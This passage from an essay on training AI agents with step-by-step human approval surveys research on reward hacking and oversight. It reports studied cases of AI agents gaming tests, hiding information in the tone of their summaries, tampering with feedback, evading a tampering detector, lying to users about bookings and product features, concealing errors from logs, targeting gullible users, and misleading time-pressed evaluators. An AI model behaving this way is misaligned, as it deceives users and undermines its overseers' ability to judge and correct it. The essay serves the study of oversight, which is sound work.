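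Some of the apparent harm from staleness may come from comparing different problems. In *DORA* (2026), fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%. But hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap disappeared. This comparison measures the quality of the answers and doesn't directly measure how much a model learns from them.

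### A week's wait, measured in updates

All these experiments used fast automatic scores. Staleness is measured in updates, not hours, which helps in applying the results to human feedback. If training updates once a minute, a score that takes ten minutes arrives ten updates late, and one that takes a week arrives about 10,000 updates late, far beyond anything in these experiments. Developers could reduce staleness by updating less often, but they would lose some of the speed gained by not waiting for feedback.

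Suppose human feedback on each batch takes a week. If training waits for that feedback before each update, a thousand updates take about nineteen years. If training can use scores that are up to k updates old, k + 1 batches can be under review at once, so it can make k + 1 updates a week and finish the thousand in about 1,000/(k + 1) weeks.

| Staleness allowed, in updates | Updates per week | Time for 1,000 updates |
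|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 years |
| 1 | 2 | 9.6 years |
| 16 | 17 | 59 weeks |
| 64 | 65 | 15 weeks |

This saves a lot of time, but it doesn't reduce the work. With a staleness of 64, reviewers have 65 batches to review at any moment instead of one. Corrections developed for mathematics problems, where the scores are exact, also may not work as well with human opinions.

### Regret under delay

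Theorists have studied late feedback in a simpler setting called *online learning*. A learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and later finds out its loss, a number measuring how bad the choice was. Its *regret* after T choices is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always taking the single best action. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per choice falls towards zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well as if it had always taken that action.

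Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that the effect of delay on regret depends on whether the scores follow a stable pattern. If each action's scores vary randomly around a fixed average, one score for an action is as informative as any other, so their algorithm puts late scores in a queue and uses them when it next needs information about that action. Delay then adds only a limited amount to the regret, however long the learner runs. For example, if nine of ten actions are each 0.1 worse than the best one and every score arrives within 100 steps, the extra regret is at most 90.

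The costs may instead change arbitrarily, so that old scores are less useful. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. A copy that has made a choice waits for its score while another copy makes the next choice. Each copy learns as if there were no delay, but it learns from only a fraction of the choices. With a constant delay of d steps, the regret grows at most in proportion to

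√((d + 1)KT).

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, improved this to

√((K + d)T),

apart from logarithmic factors, and proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. A single learner achieves this by updating whenever a score arrives, in steps small enough that its choices can't change much during the delay.

For ten actions and a million choices, the two formulas give these values, leaving out the other factors:

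| Delay, in steps | Regret with separate copies | Regret with one learner | Average per choice with one learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 32,000 | 10,500 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

A delay of 100 steps about triples the single learner's regret, but the average regret is still only 0.01 per choice. A delay of 10,000 steps is more serious over a million choices, but over a hundred million, the average regret also falls to about 0.01.

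Real reviewers won't all take the same time. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, handle delays that vary and that nobody knows in advance. They divide regret into the cost of learning without delay and the cost of drift, which is how much the learner's choices change while feedback is outstanding. When each score also tells the learner in which direction to improve, regret grows in proportion to

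√D + √T,

where D is the sum of all the delays.

A few extremely late scores can make D very large, so the learner may do better to ignore them. Suppose a million scores arrive after 10 steps each, except for 100 that take 500,000. The delay term is then about 7,700. If the learner skips the 100 late scores, the term falls to about 3,300, even after adding 1 for each skipped score.

These guarantees assume a fixed limit on the loss from any one mistake. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues put every loss between 0 and 1, and Ryabchenko and colleagues set similar limits. If the worst mistake loses $10, a regret of 10,500 corresponds to $105,000. If the agent could destroy records worth $10 million, the same formula gives $105 billion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The formulas also assume that the learner's earlier choices don't affect the possible losses at later steps, so they fit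 a long series of separate jobs better than a single job of a hundred steps, where a mistake at step 12 can spoil every later step before its score arrives.

### Which scores keep their value

Joulani and colleagues also assume that the delay is unrelated to the result. Human reviewers could easily break this assumption by approving an ordinary step within a minute but spending a week investigating a suspicious one. If the model trains on each score as soon as it arrives, during the first week it learns mainly from approvals. Skipping the scores that arrive last would be worse, because those took reviewers the most thought.

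Developers could fix this by holding all the scores in a batch until the slowest one arrives. The agent could keep working and training could use older batches in the meantime, so the system would still avoid most of the idle time, but the data it trained on would be staler.

Late scores are also less useful if people judge actions against the agent's recent behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues found when people trained a virtual dog. A reviewer might praise step 12 for fixing the sorting because agents had previously left it alone. A month later, every agent fixes the sorting, and the old praise no longer helps show what to improve. Reviewers can reduce this problem by scoring against a fixed standard, such as what a competent engineer would do with the same information.

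I think late scores can teach an agent almost as well as immediate ones if actions are labelled, standards are stable and the algorithm corrects for staleness. The experiments support this for data a few updates old, and for data up to 64 updates old with the newer corrections. They don't yet include a capable agent learning from human approval that arrives days late. A strong optimiser may be a harder case, because if it discovers a new strategy every few updates, late scores will be for strategies it has already abandoned.

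## Whether feedback may take account of what happened

By the time a late judge scores step 12, the agent has usually finished the job. The judge can give a better-informed score after seeing that the sales report now runs in ten minutes, or that half its totals are missing. But if a good-looking result raises the score for step 12, training rewards any step that makes the result look good, including loosening the check on the totals. MONA's protection depends on later events not affecting the approval, so a delay that lets them affect it could defeat the purpose of using approval.

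### Semi-myopia

Ngo considered a compromise called *semi-myopia*, in which the overseer watches the whole run before scoring each action. The algorithm is still myopic, but the scores reflect what happened after each action rather than a forecast.

The idea came from Ngo's debate with Shah, who suggested that developers could collect a full run, look at the consequences and then approve or disapprove of each action. Shah added that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use rewards until a run ends anyway.

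Ngo answered that this gives up the safety benefit. Suppose an agent's first ten actions gradually mislead the overseer into thinking that the eleventh situation is wonderful. An overseer who has watched the whole run approves of all ten, and training reinforces them. Ordinary training would do the same if the overseer gave one large reward at the end, except that here the overseer assigns the credit by hand.

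Shah agreed that if a manipulation takes ten actions, the overseer should judge before the agent has taken ten. But he pointed out that rewards also fail in other ways. The boat in OpenAI's racing game drove in circles in full view, and a person who scored each manoeuvre after watching the whole race would still have disapproved. Semi-myopia can therefore stop cheats that people recognise when they see them, but it is weak against cheats that work by looking good to the overseer.

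Hindsight can also help with safety. In one of Ngo's examples, an agent changes its plan sharply when the overseer starts paying more attention. This suggests that the original plan was manipulative, and the overseer would want to mark down the earlier step where the agent formed it. An overseer who ignored everything after that step couldn't use this evidence.

The sales report shows how much hindsight can be too much. Earlier, the overseer gave 0.8 to fixing the sorting and 0.5 to loosening the check. The report then passed 60% of the time after the fix and always after the loosened check. Suppose a late judge puts weight w on whether the report passed and 1 − w on how good the step looked beforehand. The average scores are

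fix: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

loosened check: 0.5(1 − w) + 1.0w

Training favours the fix as long as w is below about 0.43, so a little hindsight does no harm here. But the overseer can't work out this limit without knowing about the cheat. A strong optimiser might also find a cheat that scores 0.75 beforehand, almost as high as the fix, which would lower the limit to about 0.11.

### Three experiments with MONA

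Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments they had designed to reward cheating. In the two with language models, ordinary training and MONA used the same scores at each step and differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier steps.

The first environment was the programming task described earlier, in which an agent, here Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests and then the code to pass them. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, and the agent lost a little reward for long code.

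Both agents wrote better code after 300 to 400 training steps, but by about 500 the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests.

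In principle, a judge that rewarded only correctness would give trivial tests full marks. Lindner told Filan that the model scoring the tests probably also gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones, and that this was probably why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests. The team had not tried a judge that rewarded only correctness. The experiment therefore suggests that MONA can work with a weak judge, as long as the judge scores the cheat slightly lower than honest work.

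In the second environment, the agent reviewed applications for $5,000 loans. It first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor deducted points if the summary mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

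0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

An agent that used nationality could reach a score of 1. Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored much higher, although the monitor almost never penalised anything. The researchers then swapped the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the "correct" decision. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

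The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which the agent described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income and needed careful consideration.

In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone, so the penalty can't explain why it did so. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The monitor probably did little to keep the MONA agent honest either. That agent seems to have stayed honest because the reward for the loan decision never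 counted towards the summary.

The third environment was a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the run ended when the camera saw a box go in. But each box earned a point, so the agent could score more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. For approval, the researchers used the expected future score of an agent that did the task properly, with varying amounts of random error.

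The agent did the task as intended when it optimised only one step ahead, but learned to block the camera when it optimised over longer horizons. In the team's published results for a neural-network version, which Heath rechecked, ordinary training ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%, compared with zero for MONA. MONA could also retrain an agent that started out cheating every time, in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

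With errors in the approval, the agent was less reliable and needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it was less prone to cheating than with very noisy approval. Longer horizons were safe when the agent needed more boxes, and so more steps, to block the camera. Developers of a real agent wouldn't know how many steps its cheats need, so they would have to guess cautiously.

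### When approval came from results

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen version of the agent, which no longer learned, and let it make the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the summary's approval score. Training was still myopic, because only this score reinforced the summary.

The hack returned. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The researchers swapped the nationalities and confirmed that nationality was affecting the decisions.

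The frozen model could not learn a secret code, but no code was needed because the model already tended to reject applicants who sounded risky. The agent only had to find wording that led the model to the rewarded decision. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but not its incentive to influence another decision-maker whose result counted towards the agent's score.

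The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, but another of their tests complicates the label. They gave a frozen model summaries from different stages of ordinary training. Early on, the agent's hack relied on how the original model already read a summary, which they describe as closer to single-step hacking. Later, the agent also learned to decode its own hints, so the hack worked better when the agent made the decision itself. The hack that returned under MONA resembles the early one. Approval based on results had put the whole benefit of a two-step scheme into the score for its first step, and myopia doesn't prevent hacking within a single step.

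This was a small test with only one step left, but a reviewer who scores step 12 by how the report turned out creates the same incentive.

### Six ways to construct approval

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe. In the sales-report job, they would work like this:

| How the overseer decides | At step 12 of the sales-report job | What could go wrong |
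|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the job themselves | An engineer considers whether the step would help if they took over | The agent can't learn plans that the engineer couldn't complete |
| 2. Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The engineer considers whether the step will help the agent | A bad step may look useful |
| 3. Asks a more powerful predictor | A prediction market estimates whether the report will pass | Traders may foresee a successful cheat without revealing it |
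| 4. Finishes the job themselves and uses the result | The engineer takes over, in a simulator or in the real system | The agent may steer the engineer into completing a cheat |
| 5. Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent continues in a copy of the company's systems | Any cheat that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| 6. Lets the agent finish in the real world | The judge waits for the actual result and calculates the score from it | The agent has the same incentives as in ordinary training |

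The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their two main language-model experiments. They give the frozen-model result as an example of the problem with the fourth method. They have not determined how safety and performance change along this scale in a realistic setting.

A late score can belong anywhere on the scale. If a reviewer sees only what the agent had seen by step 12, the score fits the second method, whether the review takes a minute or a month. A prediction market that takes a week fits the third. Semi-myopia is close to the sixth, and identical to it if the judge considers only the final result. The chatbot system described earlier, which scores each response by the user's next message, also relies on real outcomes, though only one message ahead. The robots that practised while people answered questions remotely were also near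 the outcome-based end of the scale, because people judged how close a situation was to the goal and not how the robot got there.

Filan argued that a judge is especially vulnerable when they know that the result will look good but not that the agent will get there by cheating. A judge who doesn't foresee the good result has no reason to approve of the cheat, and a judge who understands the cheat will reject it. For example, if an agent sets up a company to pursue some target, the judge may correctly expect the company to meet the target without knowing what it will do to get there. Lindner thought this combination would be rare when people imagine a plan for themselves, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Hindsight can produce it too, because the judge learns the result without necessarily learning how it came about.

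AI judges may be especially prone to this mistake. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a known bias in which language models overlook faulty reasoning and consider only whether the final answer is correct. Such a judge might accept the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. Rewarding results can also leave faulty methods in place. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites mathematics research in which models needed feedback on each step to learn correct reasoning, although their final answers were about as accurate without it.

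### The case for hindsight

Agents can influence forecasts as well as results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a chatbot that helped shoppers choose between three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them. In the usual training method, the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. As training continued, the ratings rose while the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the televisions had it when none did.

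Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until a model has simulated the outcome of the shopper's choice. If the television turns out not to be 8K, the shopper knows this before rating the chatbot. After this training, the chatbot truthfully told the shopper that none of the three televisions was 8K.

During training, a larger language model played the shopper and simulated the outcomes. The researchers then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people. They scored the actual benefit as −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

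| | Usual training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so those ratings barely indicated which one had helped them. Hindsight training brought a much smaller improvement on a separate test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after the usual kind and 0.667 after hindsight training, where lower is better.

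Liang and colleagues argue that their method doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading the simulator, because the simulator never sees the conversation. The chatbot can influence which television the customer buys, but it can't persuade the simulator that the television has a feature it lacks. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that this solves a single-step problem, and cite their loan experiment as a warning about hindsight. For future superhuman agents, they would rather keep forecasts and address single-step hacks with better oversight.

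The two experiments are consistent with each other. In the shopping task, a good result was what people wanted, and the chatbot couldn't change the products. In the loan task, the reward counted discriminatory decisions as correct, and the agent could influence those decisions through its summary. Hindsight seems useful when the result measures the right thing and the agent can't interfere with the evidence. The sales report may meet neither condition, because a report that passes its checks can still contain wrong totals, and the agent can change the checks. A strong optimiser is more likely to interfere, since it will search for any way to influence the evidence.

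Longer jobs are also harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture the effects of a process with many stages. The simulator only had to check a product's features for the shopper, but for the report it might have to predict how 88 more steps would affect a company's systems.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Some agents could tamper with the feedback itself, for example by pressing a button that adds points to it. Decoupled approval, the method from Uesato and colleagues, addresses this problem. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes the first and submits the second for scoring. Training uses that score to make the second action more or less likely.

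Suppose the agent is equally likely to do honest work, which deserves 0.8, or to press the button, which deserves 0.2. Pressing the button adds 5 to whatever score the overseer gives at that step. If the overseer scores the action the agent takes, pressing the button gets 5.2 and honest work gets 0.8. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time, whichever action is under review. This adds 2.5 to both average scores, so honest work gets 3.3, pressing the button gets 2.7, and training favours honest work.

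The general argument works the same way. Let k be the action under review, δ(k) its honest score, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

Here E means an average, and ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's weights that makes k more likely. The average splits this way because the agent draws its two actions independently. The last factor averages to zero, so tampering doesn't affect the average update.

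Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could change it by pushing or throwing them. With ordinary rewards, the agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected very little. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector didn't help, because the agent learned to evade it and tampered in 84%. The researchers tested two algorithms with approval, with these results:

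| | Policy gradients | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic training on approval for the action taken | 18% of episodes with tampering | 26% |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 12% |

An agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so some of the remaining tampering was probably accidental. The results are averages of only two training runs, and the approval came from a trained network, not from people. Myopic training accounted for most of the improvement. Myopically trained agents didn't seek out the blocks, but tampered with any they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced this tampering.

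This method suits delayed feedback, because the overseer can review the second action while the agent carries on with the first. Uesato and colleagues compare it with holding every action until the overseer approves it, which gives similar protection against tampering but makes the agent wait.

However, the proof assumes that tampering changes every action's score by the same amount. An action that raises its own score in particular can break this assumption. For example, an agent might rewrite the reviewers' guidelines to say that rewriting guidelines is good, which would make it more likely to do so again. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work when such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

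The method needs an accurate overseer, and it doesn't prevent damage from the first action, which the agent takes without review. The overseer may also find the second action harder to judge, because nobody has seen its effects.

### Judging late without seeing the result

With decoupled approval, no result exists for the action under review, so the judge can't reward it for looking successful. For actions the agent did take, developers could aim for the same effect by hiding the results from the judge. The system would save what the agent had seen by step 12 and what it proposed to do, and the judge would later see only that record.

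An AI judge can easily be set up to give feedback late without knowing the results. In the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model that scored the tests never saw the code that followed, so scoring them a month later would have had the same effect on the agent's incentives. Decoupled approval also comes close to this arrangement, but the network in the apple experiment gave its scores immediately. Neither experiment used people who gave feedback days later without knowing the results.

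Keeping results from people is harder. A reviewer at the company may already know that the sales report works, because they use it every morning. An outsider wouldn't know, but might lack the knowledge to judge the step. The records can also reveal results, since the record for step 13 shows what step 12 did. To prevent this, reviewers could judge the steps in order and submit each score before opening the next record. Twenty reviewers could still split a hundred steps, each judging five in a row and seeing all the earlier records but none of the later ones.

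The reviewer must also use records that the agent can't change. Suppose the agent alters the company's documentation at step 20 to say that loosening checks is standard practice. If the reviewer then consults it while judging step 12, that later edit has influenced the score, even though the reviewer hasn't seen the final report.

This kind of review also brings back the capability problem that Ngo raised. The reviewer may have a week, but still has to predict whether the step will help. The extra time helps when the answer is in the code or a long document. It helps less when the answer depends on how customers respond to a new report, because the reviewer can't use their response even after it arrives.

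Feedback that ignores outcomes can also reinforce harmful steps that looked safe. Suppose the agent's new sorting function deletes old records. A reviewer who sees only the proposal might give it 0.8, and training would reinforce the step even though everyone else already knows about the deletion. The developers could stop training and repair the system, but changing the score because of the damage would make approval depend on the outcome again.

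One option is to let results lower a score but never raise it. In the sales-report example, suppose the judge deducts p from the score whenever the report fails. With the honest fix, the report fails 40% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 − 0.4p. With the loosened check, the report never appears to fail, so the score stays at 0.5. If p is above 0.75, training favours the loosened check. Such penalties give the agent a reason to hide failures, even though success earns it nothing extra.

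A better approach might be to investigate the failure and tell reviewers what caused it. If the investigators find that a command deletes old records, reviewers can apply that knowledge to every proposal that uses it, including proposals that happened to cause no damage. They would still judge each proposal from its saved record, but they would better understand what the proposal could do. The agent could still gain by misleading the investigators, so they would need evidence the agent couldn't alter.

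## Whether people can judge a strong optimiser in subtle cases

Good records help only if the overseer can tell a good step from a bad one. Every overseer makes mistakes, most of which do little harm in ordinary work. These mistakes matter more when a strong optimiser searches many proposals for the one that will score best, because a proposal can score well either because it is good or because the overseer misjudges it.

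### How search picks out mistakes

We can write the overseer's approval of a proposal as

score = value + error,

where value is how good the proposal really is and error is the overseer's misjudgement. Suppose that value and error are independent, and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent submits the first proposal it comes up with, the overseer is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, and the errors average out to zero.

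Now suppose the agent comes up with 1,000 proposals, predicts the overseer's score for each and submits the best. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about

3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

The winning proposal has a value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3, because value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. The overseer therefore thinks the proposal is twice as good as it is. An overseer who made no errors would have got a proposal worth 3.2.

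When errors are normally distributed, more search still finds more valuable proposals. The best of a million proposals scores about 6.9, and half of that is value. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that search can stop helping if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If value has much lighter tails and is independent of the errors, then raising the score a proposal must reach eventually leaves the proposals that pass worth no more on average than proposals picked at random.

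For example, suppose the overseer overrates one proposal in 100 by more than 10 points, one in 10,000 by more than 100, and so on. The winning proposals then compare as follows.

| Errors | Proposals searched | Typical winning score | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 38 | 0.08 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

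If the overseer's errors are heavy-tailed, the proposal the overseer rates highest is almost always the one they overrate most, and it is hardly better than the average proposal.

Bounded scores prevent this extreme result, as Kwa and colleagues note, because an overseer who scores from 0 to 1 can't be wrong by 1,000 points. However, a strong optimiser may find many proposals that score 1, and the scores then can't separate the excellent ones from those that exploit the overseer's blind spots.

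The researchers also tested two open-source reward models and found mostly light tails. When they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, the best they found scored only modestly higher than usual. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of value. Their tests didn't measure how human reviewers' errors are distributed.

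### Five kinds of subtle case

The calculation treats errors as random, but reviewers' mistakes have causes. In the sales-report job, an overseer could go wrong in at least five ways:

- The overseer can't see a relevant fact. A command failed, and the agent sent the error message to a place where nobody looks.
- The flaw takes longer to find than the overseer has. The new sorting function loses records dated 29 February, which an engineer would need two hours to notice.
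- Several approved steps do harm only in combination. Step 12 removes a check for duplicate sales because another program repeats it, and step 30 switches off the other program.
- Experts disagree. Two senior engineers have opposite views on whether to move the report to a different database.
- The agent persuades the overseer. Its proposal comes with twenty reasons, three of them false, and the overseer believes them all.

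### Facts that never reach the judge

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on judgements from people who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs two programs and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can discard error messages, so an empty log may mean that the second installation failed or that the agent never tried it.

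Suppose the person would give −5 for a failure they can see, −6 for one they know the agent hid, and 0 for an installation the agent didn't attempt. If they see an empty log and think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, they give −0.6 on average. So the agent scores higher by hiding a failure than by reporting it, unless the person thinks that chance is above 83%.

Lang and colleagues compare the true reward for an episode with its apparent reward, which is what the person expects it to be after seeing the log. The person's errors are

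overestimation = max(0, apparent − true)

underestimation = max(0, true − apparent).

Training favours whichever policy has the highest apparent reward. The researchers prove that if this policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, the trained agent must show at least one of two behaviours. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better by making the person overestimate it more than they would the best policy. In *overjustification*, it makes the person underestimate it less than they would the best policy, but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole hour's meeting proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

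The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the person sees. It holds even with unlimited feedback, so collecting more judgements of the same logs doesn't help. Modelling what the person believes can help. In four small tests with a simulated person, the usual method never found the best policy, while a method given the person's actual beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

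In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw a language model learn similar behaviour. They trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted to book a trip. The booking tool always failed, but the users saw only the assistant's messages and tended to rate it down when it admitted the failure. The assistant learned to tell them it had made the booking.

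The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who decides to stay at home may never find out that the tool failed.

### Flaws that outlast the time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people under time pressure. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They could check the model's argument for its answer against the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

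The researchers compared the models before and after training on three reward signals. Two were reward models trained on human judgements of answers. The third, for programming, rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, to imitate the simple tests that people tend to write.

| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | After training |
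|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| People's choices between two chatbots' answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| The two easiest programming tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the reading task, they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people relied on running tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official tests.

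Carelessness doesn't explain these results. In the reading task, people used the full three minutes for both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Each answer was a single step, so the experiment shows the kind of hacking that myopic training doesn't prevent. The models were small by today's standards, and the hacking took very little search to produce.

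### Changes that looked good one at a time

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

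OpenAI's automated tests of an update to GPT‑4o looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

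This harm came from people combining changes to a training process, whereas the overseer in the sales-report job has to worry about an agent combining its own actions, but in both cases it is hard to judge the parts separately. The episode is also evidence for using a few experienced reviewers rather than many quick ratings, though the testers couldn't say precisely what was wrong. Two days of ordinary use settled the question, but an overseer who approves actions in advance doesn't have that kind of evidence.

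### When experts disagree

An overseer's score is less meaningful when another equally qualified overseer would give a different one. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, measured such disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

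If half the variation is subjective, value and error have equal spreads, as in the calculation with 1,000 proposals. An agent that could predict one reviewer's scores would then gain as much from that reviewer's tastes as from the quality of its work. Averaging the scores of four reviewers would halve the spread of the error and raise the value of the winner from 2.3 to 2.9, but only if the reviewers err independently. Averaging does not reduce the error from a mistaken belief that all four share.

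### Judges who can be persuaded

Some reviewers are also easier to manipulate than others. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to act as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them.

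The chatbot still behaved appropriately with everyone else, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't change. In a version where every user rewarded encouragement, the researchers mixed in safety training, but this had little effect on the harmful advice even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The safety training did improve the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

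An agent that has information about who will review its work could learn to treat one reviewer differently, even in a team of fifty, where one person is 2% of the reviewers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Developers could keep the reviewer's identity from the agent by choosing the reviewer at random after the agent has submitted its proposal.

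But by 2026, AI systems had become good at persuading people in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved people's views on a policy by 8.3 points and AI moved them by about 13. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

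AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense of whether a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

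These people were giving opinions on public policy, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. A reviewer with access to the company's code can check many of an agent's claims, but ten minutes for a proposal with 37 claims leaves about 16 seconds for each. Limiting the length of an agent's explanations may therefore help, as may asking reviewers to examine the proposed change before they read the agent's case for it.

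### Experts checking AI research in 2026

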